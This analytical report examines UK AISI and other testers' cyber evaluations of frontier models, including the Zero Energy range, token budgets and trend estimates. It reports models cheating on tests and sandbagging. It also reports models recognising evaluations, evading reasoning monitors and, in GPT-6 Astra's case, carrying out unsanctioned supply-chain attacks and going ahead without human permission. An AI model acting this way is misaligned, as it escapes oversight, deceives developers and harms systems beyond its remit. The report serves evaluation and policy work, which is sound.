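AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises AISI's technical report. SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the computers sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and each one runs endpoint protection software, which looks for and blocks malicious activity.

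In each of its earlier ranges, AISI had planted a way in for an attacker to find. The biggest change in Zero Energy was that AISI planted none, so a model had to find weaknesses that the builders and reviewers had missed, which is much closer to what a real attacker does.

The model started each run on a machine connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems and no internet access. AISI told the model only its goal, which was to gain administrator control of the research section.

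AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested from 10 to 13 November, solved the range in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every run.

The newer model also needed less time and money. At the median, a GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median run took about three times as long. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's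 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it, and does not show how a human attacker would have done.

If a model has no failures in 12 runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its true success rate is about 78%. A model with success rate p succeeds in all 12 runs with probability p¹², which equals 0.05 when p = 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the bound is about 76%. It falls to about 66% if the interrupted run counts as a failure, although nothing suggests that the model caused the fault.

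These bounds apply only to repeated attacks on one network. They don't measure what share of well-secured networks the model could break into, because AISI tried only one, Zero Energy. Even if AISI had picked it at random from all the well-secured networks in the country, the same formula with a sample of one would give a lower bound of 5% (0.05^(1/1)). To raise that bound, AISI would need to test the model on several different networks, because another hundred runs on the same range would not raise it.

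How the models worked is a better reason to expect success elsewhere. According to the technical report, they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. A model that can investigate an unfamiliar system has some chance on networks its testers never thought of, including those with no known weaknesses, where a model that only applies known techniques will get stuck. Tests on real software offer some support for this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found unknown flaws in widely used programs and mobile systems that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

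### The mistake in the set-up

AISI meant the models to start outside the company and break through its outward-facing machines first. A misconfigured router let them skip that stage and reach protected internal services directly. They still had no login details, but Thesis9 quotes AISI calling the starting position "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold.

Zero Energy therefore provides no good evidence that these models can get into a hardened network from outside, but it does show that they can go from a foothold to control of the most sensitive systems. That is still a serious ability, since attackers often get a foothold by simpler means, such as a stolen password or an employee who opens a malicious attachment. The mistake also barely affects the comparison with The Last Ones, where AISI gave the models access to the network on purpose. AISI plans to test the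 outside start and the foothold separately in the next version of the range.

Other features of the test helped the models. AISI turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The software had no security updates from September 2026 or later. A company that keeps its software updated and uses those protections would be harder to attack, though many companies do neither.

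The details matter because officials may use results like these to classify a model. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical", its highest level, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems in the real world without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as a "rapid advance in cyber capability since April", and AISI thinks it supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy fits the second condition fairly well, but it cannot establish the first because it simulates a single company, and that condition requires attacks on many real systems.

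### Why success counts for more than failure

A successful run proves that a model can do the task under the conditions of the test. Later failures can only lower the estimate of how often it succeeds. A failed run may mean that the model lacks the ability, but the model may also have run out of tokens, had a poor prompt, lacked a tool that an attacker would have given it, or been unlucky.

The set-up of an attack simulation can matter a great deal. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that the consultancy tested 18 models on breaking into a live network and that only Claude Mythos finished. Booz Allen then tried a cheap harness (another word for a scaffold), and this closed the gap. A government that had seen only the first result would have greatly overestimated Mythos's lead, and might have restricted that model while ignoring others that needed only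 some inexpensive software to catch up.

Repeated failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed. Suppose an official thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a certain ability, and the model then fails all ten runs of a test. If a model with the ability would succeed at least once in ten runs 97% of the time, the chance that this model has it falls from 50% to about 3% (0.03 ÷ 1.03). If the scaffold is so poor that a model with the ability would succeed at least once only half the time, the chance falls only to about 33% (0.5 ÷ 1.5). A report of failure therefore means little without an account of the elicitation.

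Luck also affects test results more when successes are rare. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its tries will occasionally fail all ten runs of a test. An attacker who could pay for 50 independent tries would still be almost certain to succeed at least once, even though the institute had recorded only failures.

AISI had planted no route through Zero Energy, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there might have meant that none existed. The Astra models succeeded, which ruled that out. Sol was clearly worse than they were at this task in this set-up, but according to Thesis9, AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A company would therefore be unwise to treat Sol as harmless on this evidence.

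This is a problem for anyone who wants to use tests to show that a model is safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, November 2024) sets out a template for a "cyber inability argument", a structured case that a model's risk is acceptable because the model cannot do enough damage. The argument relies on the model failing tests, so whoever makes it must persuade a sceptic that the testers tried everything a capable attacker would try. OpenAI can no longer make this argument for its strongest models, which it rates as Critical. The argument remains relevant for weaker models, including open-weight ones, but whether it should be believed depends on the quality of the elicitation.

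Even the models' successes in AISI's tests probably understate what an attacker could do. The institute calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget, or a person steering the model when it gets stuck could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although many real attackers would use them that way.

### What the missing defenders change

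The usual objection to these results is that nobody was defending the network. That is fair for the spring tests, which The Decoder pointed out had no active defenders, no security monitoring and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added automated endpoint protection, and the models got past it. But according to Zorz, AISI itself cautions that the range had no security operations centre (the team that watches for alerts) and that neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack.

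This matters most when calculating the chance of success over repeated runs. The 97% figure for ten tries is correct only if the tries are independent. They are independent on a range that AISI resets after every run, but on a real network a failed attack may alert the defenders. If each try has a 30% chance of success, and after each failure there is a 50% chance that the defenders notice and lock the attacker out for good, the chance of succeeding within ten tries falls from 97% to about 46%.

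Detection during a single attack matters too. If each of 32 steps carried a 2% risk of being detected and stopped, an attacker who otherwise made no mistakes would finish about 52% of the time. At 5% a step that falls to 19%, and at 10% to 3%. Nobody has published the actual risk per step for an AI attacker, and success depends on it so heavily that results from undefended networks cannot be used to estimate results on defended ones.

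The ranges also don't show how noisy a model has to be. On an undefended range, a model can try a thousand passwords in a minute without consequences, so it has no reason to be careful. It might be just as successful if it worked slowly and quietly, or it might fail without noisy methods.

There is some evidence that models can get past automated defences. The AI safety lab Nuwa tested models on its own open ranges, and *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that some of them altered their attack code to get past the protection on individual machines. Zero Energy agrees. Neither result shows whether a model could stay hidden from a team monitoring the whole network.

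The objection is much weaker, though, for the many organisations without good monitoring. A small firm may have antivirus software but nobody who reads its alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would fit into a night when the office was empty, and its median run into a weekend. In April AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks to which the attacker already had access. Zero Energy justifies extending that conclusion to some networks that have strong technical controls but nobody monitoring them.

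Real networks also differ from ranges in ways that help the attacker. They have users who reuse passwords, and old machines that have been forgotten. Zero Energy had neither, and it was smaller than most company networks, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to explore, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The lack of cloud services may matter as much as the lack of defenders. AISI acknowledges that most organisations use cloud services to manage their logins, and that a network kept entirely on a company's own premises is "unusual today". It is unclear whether a model that can take over such a network could also take over one where a large cloud provider checks every login. AISI would need a different range to find out, because adding a security team to Zero Energy would not test this.

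The test's goal was also narrow. A run ended in success when the model obtained a secret belonging to the research section's main administrator account. The model did not have to keep its access for weeks, copy large amounts of data unnoticed, or shut anything down. An attacker with that much control could usually do serious harm quite quickly, but the range did not test whether the model could.

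### What a defended range would settle

In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. The most informative experiment would keep the network, the model and the budget the same and change only the defence. In some runs nobody would respond to alerts. In others an automated system would cut off suspicious machines, or a human team would respond as it would at work. Comparing the model's success rates with and without a response would show how much each defence helped.

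A few runs would be enough to detect a large effect from defenders. If GPT-6.2 Astra went from 12 successes in 12 without defenders to six in 12 with them, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. A drop to nine in 12 would be inconclusive, since chance would produce a split that uneven about 22% of the time. AISI would need many more runs to measure a modest benefit, and human defenders make runs expensive. They would have to watch for about 185 hours to cover 12 runs at the median of 15.4 hours. A team that has seen one attack will also recognise the next, so AISI would have to bring in new teams or change the network between runs.

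The testers could also tell the model that a run ends if somebody detects the attack. If the model's success rate stayed about the same, AISI would know that it can avoid detection when it has to. If the rate fell sharply, monitoring would look like a very good investment for organisations that can afford it. AISI could also measure how much time defenders have by recording when the first alert appeared, when somebody acted on it and when the model reached its goal. An alert in the second hour of a 15-hour attack is useful only to a team that responds in time to stop it.

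A team on a range knows that an attack is coming, while a real security team has other work to do and sees false alarms every day. Governments already test real teams with human attackers. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one such exercise, in which the agency's red team spent about three months imitating real attackers at an American critical infrastructure organisation that had asked for the test. This doesn't show how much slower people are than a model that needs 15 hours, because the red team was working against a live organisation, whereas the model attacked a small simulated network that nobody was watching.

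## How test results can mislead

Even in a realistic test environment, a model's score depends partly on how the testers ran the test. Small token budgets make models look weaker than they are, and undetected cheating makes them look stronger. A model might also hold back because it has recognised the test. Comparing scores can also mislead officials, because a test may have become too easy to separate the best models, or a trend may depend on a handful of tasks.

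### Budgets that stop a model too early

Until late 2025, testers had good reason to keep token budgets small. Most models soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so longer runs cost more without producing many more successes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular in March 2026, reports that newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only after passing 10 million. With a cap of 10 million, AISI would have recorded that the models could not solve those tasks.

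The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. There are about 4.6 doublings between those budgets, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take a budget of 100 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that would take 200 million.

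These runs are cheap for an attacker. At 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. An institute has to pay for many more runs, but 100 tasks with ten runs each would still cost about $10,000 per model at that average. Cost is therefore a poor reason for a government to rely on small token budgets for tasks of this kind.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether larger budgets also help on tasks other than hacking. The AISI researchers ran six models on five other benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). When a run grew too long for a model to read at once, a summary replaced the earlier part so the model could keep working. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the budgets that testers usually allow.

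| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
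| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small mainly because testers already allow large token budgets there. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between one million and ten million tokens. On HealthBench, a budget about 600 times the usual one made almost no difference, probably because a model cannot test medical advice the way it can run a program. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, as in hacking, where an exploit either works or doesn't. The FrontierMath result is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

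Some of the researchers' choices raise scores. Models could submit many answers in one run, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. These choices are reasonable for testing hacking, because a real attacker quickly finds out whether a stolen password works. They would be much less reasonable for biology, where a novice with five protocols may not know which one is right.

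Small token budgets lower scores most on long tasks. AISI compared the tokens models needed with the time human experts took on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. When the human time doubled, the tokens needed multiplied by roughly 1.6 to 2 (a fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0). A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that most resemble real attacks. For example, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens.

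AISI now runs models at several budgets and reports how the score changes between them. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, AISI treats that score as a minimum. The institute is also trying to find the smallest budget beyond which a model solves no new tasks, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

Irregular also suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose ten runs at $4 each produce one success, ten at $10 produce five, and ten at $30 produce six. The cost per success is $40, then $20, then $50. It falls at first because more attempts have time to finish, then rises because the extra money mostly goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. The measure is useful to officials because it is close to what an attacker would have to pay.

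### Cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Without being prompted to cheat, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer.

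The analysis covered GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to the news site CyberScoop. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large effect on how much it cheats.

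Cheating raises a score only when it succeeds. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old test logs in late 2025 to find out how often it did. On Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs. On CAISI's internal CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit known software flaws, the figure was at least 4.8%. Models had crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the flaw, and the automated scorer had counted this as a success.

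If cheating adds 4.8 points to a model's score, the error matters little when the model solves 80% of the tasks without cheating, but it almost doubles the score when the model solves only 5%. So cheating distorts results most on very hard tasks, where officials look for the first signs of a new danger.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how bad the problem can get. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR (2026) therefore calculated the time horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways:

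- Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.
- Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

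METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this mainly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and very little on its own test.

There is no correct way to score a run in which the model cheated. A model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate the model's ability. Leaving out such runs can remove most of the evidence on the hardest tasks, as it did for METR. The best solution is to close the loophole and run the task again, although testers may not have time to do this before a release.

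Cyber tests are also hard to interpret because real criminals do not follow rules. A model that breaks into the testers' own server has shown some hacking ability, even if the task was meant to measure something else. Finding a published solution shows much less, because an attacker would have no such guide to breaking into a particular hospital. Testers have to check how a model succeeded before they can judge how much ability the success shows.

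AISI uses a language model to flag suspicious runs, and its staff read transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published results. Asking the model is not a good substitute for these checks, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

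Hamin and Edelman recommend writing clearer rules, closing loopholes and agreeing on which tools models may use in each benchmark. Cutting off internet access would stop models from looking up answers, but it would also take away something every real attacker has. For this reason, the AI Security Institute allowed internet access in the tests that led to its August incident.

### Models that hold back

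*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance in a test, which makes a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. The law firm CMS writes in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) that AISI's trends report found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. In 2025 AISI also searched its past test runs for overt signs of sandbagging and found none, though some models had recognised that they were being tested.

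This is reassuring only if AISI would have noticed sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between a red team and a blue team that tested whether sandbagging can be detected. The red team trained some models to do badly on certain evaluations unless the prompt contained a password. It trained others as honest decoys, and gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which evaluations.

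AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes ten methods the blue team tried. Reading transcripts and prompting the models to confess mostly failed, partly because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate weaker models very closely. Probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, worked better. But the odd habits later caused so many false alarms that the blue team lost confidence in the probes.

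Training was the most effective method. When the blue team trained a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the evaluation, the model's full performance returned in every case. Honest models improved too, so this did not reliably show which models had been sandbagging. That is acceptable for a tester who only wants to measure ability, since the score will be right either way. It matters more to anyone deciding whether to trust the model with other work, because a model that hides its abilities may be deceptive in other ways.

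The method also has practical limits. Outside testers often cannot train the models they receive, and they need a correct example to train on, which is hard to produce for an open-ended task such as a new kind of attack. The researchers add in a companion post on the Alignment Forum, *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, that they only used tests with clear correct answers and that one blue team was too few to estimate detection rates. Passwords are also an imperfect stand-in for real sandbagging, because a model that chose to sandbag would have to work out when to do it, which might make it easier to catch.

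*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses reports that the model silently does worse work when the subject is AI safety. These reports don't show that GPT-6 Astra hides its hacking ability, and its success in every completed run on Zero Energy suggests that it didn't do so there. But AISI's failure to find spontaneous sandbagging in older models is no longer very reassuring.

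Models are getting better at recognising tests. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

Anthropic looks for internal signs that its own models recognise tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that reviewers linked such signs to a choice the model made in 43% of behavioural audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much the recognition changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because recognition is a problem for testers only if it changes behaviour. Testers could measure the effect by giving a model the same tasks with and without obvious signs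 of a test.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, the effect probably depends on the type of test. The model could hold back in a test of dangerous ability, while in a test of behaviour it could behave better than it would in normal use. Neither possibility casts much doubt on a success at a hard hacking task, since a model cannot fake an ability it lacks except by cheating.

### Tests that become too easy

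A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. The AI Security Institute's suite of separate cyber tasks was close to saturated by May 2026. Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. With the same cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once the institute removed the cap.

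A perfect record on six tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that could solve only 61% of all tasks of that kind would still have a 5% chance of solving six chosen at random (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The record also doesn't show how the model would do on much longer tasks.

A saturated test, on which models score near the maximum, hides differences between them. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, so the newer model seemed slightly better. On Zero Energy, which was hard for both models, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. The two tests measure different things, but an official who saw only the six-point gap would have had no reason to expect such a large difference.

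An old test can also exaggerate what a model can do. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have read about the older ones during training. Either way, the 39% is a better guide to how the model would handle a newly discovered flaw.

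Testers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but building one is slow. AISI's Zero Energy cyber range took five months to build, and *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI expected it to remain unsolved for some time. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it will more than double while AISI builds a similar range. Testers can still get some use from a saturated test by comparing how long successful runs take and what they cost.

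The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps its older tasks useful by limiting the models it tests. When it estimates time horizons, it caps models at 2.5 million tokens and gives them a simple scaffold. AISI says that without the cap, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. These limits are a sensible way to compare one model with the next, but the resulting horizons are well below what the models could reach with an attacker's budget.

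### Trends that keep changing

To estimate a model's cyber time horizon, AISI first needs to know how long each task takes a human expert. By May 2026 it had timed experts on more than a third of its tasks, and it used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate. With 2.5 million tokens per task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate.

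The choice of success rate makes a large difference. A simple curve of this kind is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon at 50%, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the chance of success is 80% when t is one hour, so a newspaper could describe the same model as having a four-hour or a one-hour horizon. If k is 0.5, the 80% horizon is only 15 minutes. To estimate k well, testers need tasks that are long enough for the model to fail, and AISI was running out of those.

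AISI estimates the trend by plotting the horizons of the best models against time and fitting an exponential curve. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Horizons would grow about 2.8 times a year at the slower rate and about 5.9 times at the faster one. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would reach eight hours at the slower rate and about 34 hours at the faster one.

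The February estimate covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, while AISI's trends report described growth since early 2023. If the earlier estimate used those older results, part of the revision comes from dropping the slower years. The revision doesn't mean that progress suddenly sped up over the winter.

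Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In May the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Leaving out any one of the earlier models moves the 4.7-month doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but across that range growth varies from 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, which makes it less likely that the fast growth AISI measured is a quirk of its own task suite.

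The small number of long tasks is a bigger weakness. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. A different six might have been much harder or easier for models, which would have changed the longest horizons.

Token budgets affect the trend too. In July AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the 80% horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14 hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the same increase would take about 13 months of progress. A government that changed its budget between two tests without saying so could easily mistake the change for a year's progress. The 14-hour figure is also an extrapolation if AISI's suite has not changed since May, when its longest task took 12 hours.

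Newer models gain more from large token budgets, so a larger budget makes the trend steeper as well as higher. For models released in the year to July, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one, which is equivalent to growth of about 17 times a year. AISI has not published 2.9 months as an estimate, but the calculation shows how much a trend can depend on the token budget, which few readers of a headline would think to ask about.

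### What a minister can infer

Suppose AISI tells a minister that a new model solved 30% of the institute's hardest cyber tasks with ten million tokens per attempt. If staff have read the transcripts, the minister can treat 30% as a minimum. She should ask whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out, and what it would cost to keep going. A low score justifies inaction only if extra tokens had stopped raising it and the testers had looked seriously for hidden ability.

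A minister can infer from a ranking that one model is better than another on the tested tasks if both had the same budget and tools and the gap is too large to be luck. A ranking at a small budget may understate the newer model's lead. Two models that both score close to 100% may still differ in capability. A model that leads overall may also be worse at some tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A minister worried about one kind of attack should therefore ask for the results on that kind.

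The trend is good enough evidence for the minister to plan on the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubling in months rather than years, but not to predict when a model will be able to take over a particular kind of defended network. If replacing old hospital computers takes 18 months, the length of those tasks would grow nearly fivefold in that time at the rate estimated in November, and about 14-fold at the rate estimated in February. She should choose a plan that still works at the faster rate, because AISI's estimates of the growth rate have so far been too low.

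## What state testers learn that developers would not tell them

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it published a long safety report that included plenty of bad news. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI probably could not reliably detect the model secretly holding back in a test. AISI's work on Astra shows why governments should still test a model whose developer discloses this much. Astra did far better than its predecessor in OpenAI's test of whether the model stays within its permissions, but worse in AISI's. State testers can also compare rival companies' models and examine models whose developers publish almost nothing about safety. But they see most unreleased models only if the companies agree.

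### GPT-6 Astra in the hands of three testers

OpenAI could test Astra in ways that no outsider could match. Its security experts asked the model to break into a widely used, well-protected browser and operating system, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. It also found a way, within 12 hours, to turn limited access to the operating system into full control.

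OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, letting each model take the next turn with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A government institute could not repeat this test without OpenAI's records of its employees' work.

The private tester Irregular worked with OpenAI but used its own challenges, which involve real software and hardware. Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. This supports OpenAI's claim of a large jump in hacking ability, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its browser test was run with the browser's sandbox switched off, so the attack would not have taken over an ordinary browser. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra escape the sandbox as well, but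 their tests used different targets and may have used a different amount of computing.

Irregular's hardest grade, Elite, had only seven challenges, and Astra failed them all. A model that could solve 35% of such challenges would still fail all seven about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). The grades are predictions of difficulty, and they were poor predictions for Sol, which solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. A government that wanted to know whether Astra can break into well-protected systems would have to weigh OpenAI's two detailed successes against Irregular's failures. AISI's own evidence on this, the Zero Energy range results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), appeared three months after the release.

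Before the release, AISI focused on how Astra behaves and how easily people could monitor it. Developers use monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and these become less useful if the model can control what it writes. In AISI's test, Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, against 48% for Sol. OpenAI ran a similar test and, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, got 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. AISI's result mostly confirmed what OpenAI had found.

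AISI noticed a fault that OpenAI could easily have missed. Outside users receive summaries of the model's reasoning, and on long simulated cyberattacks up to 80% of the summaries were missing. AISI had planned to use the summaries to monitor its cyber tests. OpenAI's staff need them less because they can read the full reasoning.

On the main question about monitoring, though, OpenAI went further than the government. It tested Astra against actual monitors, and Astra sometimes got past them. AISI did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent and made no claim about whether the model evades monitoring. It said limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis.

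### The result that contradicted OpenAI's

Both testers wanted to know whether Astra would attack computers it had no permission to access. In an earlier incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI imitated that situation by giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placing a vulnerable server nearby that held the answer but was off limits.

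OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol went after such targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch post, which calls Astra "our most aligned model", gives 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra on what appears to be the same test.

AISI wrote a different test, which gave Astra hard hacking tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in a setting where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the computers and websites, so Astra could not harm anyone. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that the real target uses. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It invented identities to deceive developers, and made useful contributions to a project to win trust before trying to add malicious code. AISI's *GPT-6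 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) adds that Astra behaved this way more often than Sol or GPT-5.5.

The most likely explanation is that Astra obeys explicit rules much better than Sol but oversteps when no rule covers the situation. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs, or 0.4%. This agrees with OpenAI's claim that the model respects explicit restrictions. It also means that anyone who uses the model for security work can reduce the risk by writing down what is off limits. But few people can list in advance every system that an agent must leave alone, so the 12% matters more than OpenAI's 0% to someone giving Astra a loosely worded job.

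In runs that AISI had chosen because they were more likely to produce out-of-scope behaviour, Astra always reasoned about what was in scope. It tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases it had recognised that the messages were automated.

The 12% rate may not hold in real use, partly because AISI had turned off the filters that would normally block such attacks. Astra also often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes that nothing is real, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do on the internet. AISI accepts this, but notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking. AISI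 was running further experiments to find out how much Astra's suspicions affected its actions.

The published rates also differ. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure more than twice the one in the system card. The system card's 60 successes in 499 runs have a 95% interval of about 9% to 15%, so chance does not explain the gap. The two figures may cover different sets of simulations or count different actions as attacks. Officials who want to compare Astra with its successor will need to know why the figures differ.

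Apollo Research, a private AI safety lab, got a result closer to OpenAI's. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and at one setting Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% of samples. Apollo therefore did not think that low rates of misbehaviour were substantial evidence in either direction.

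| Tester | What it measured | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tests in which the model went after an off-limits server | 0% | 56% |
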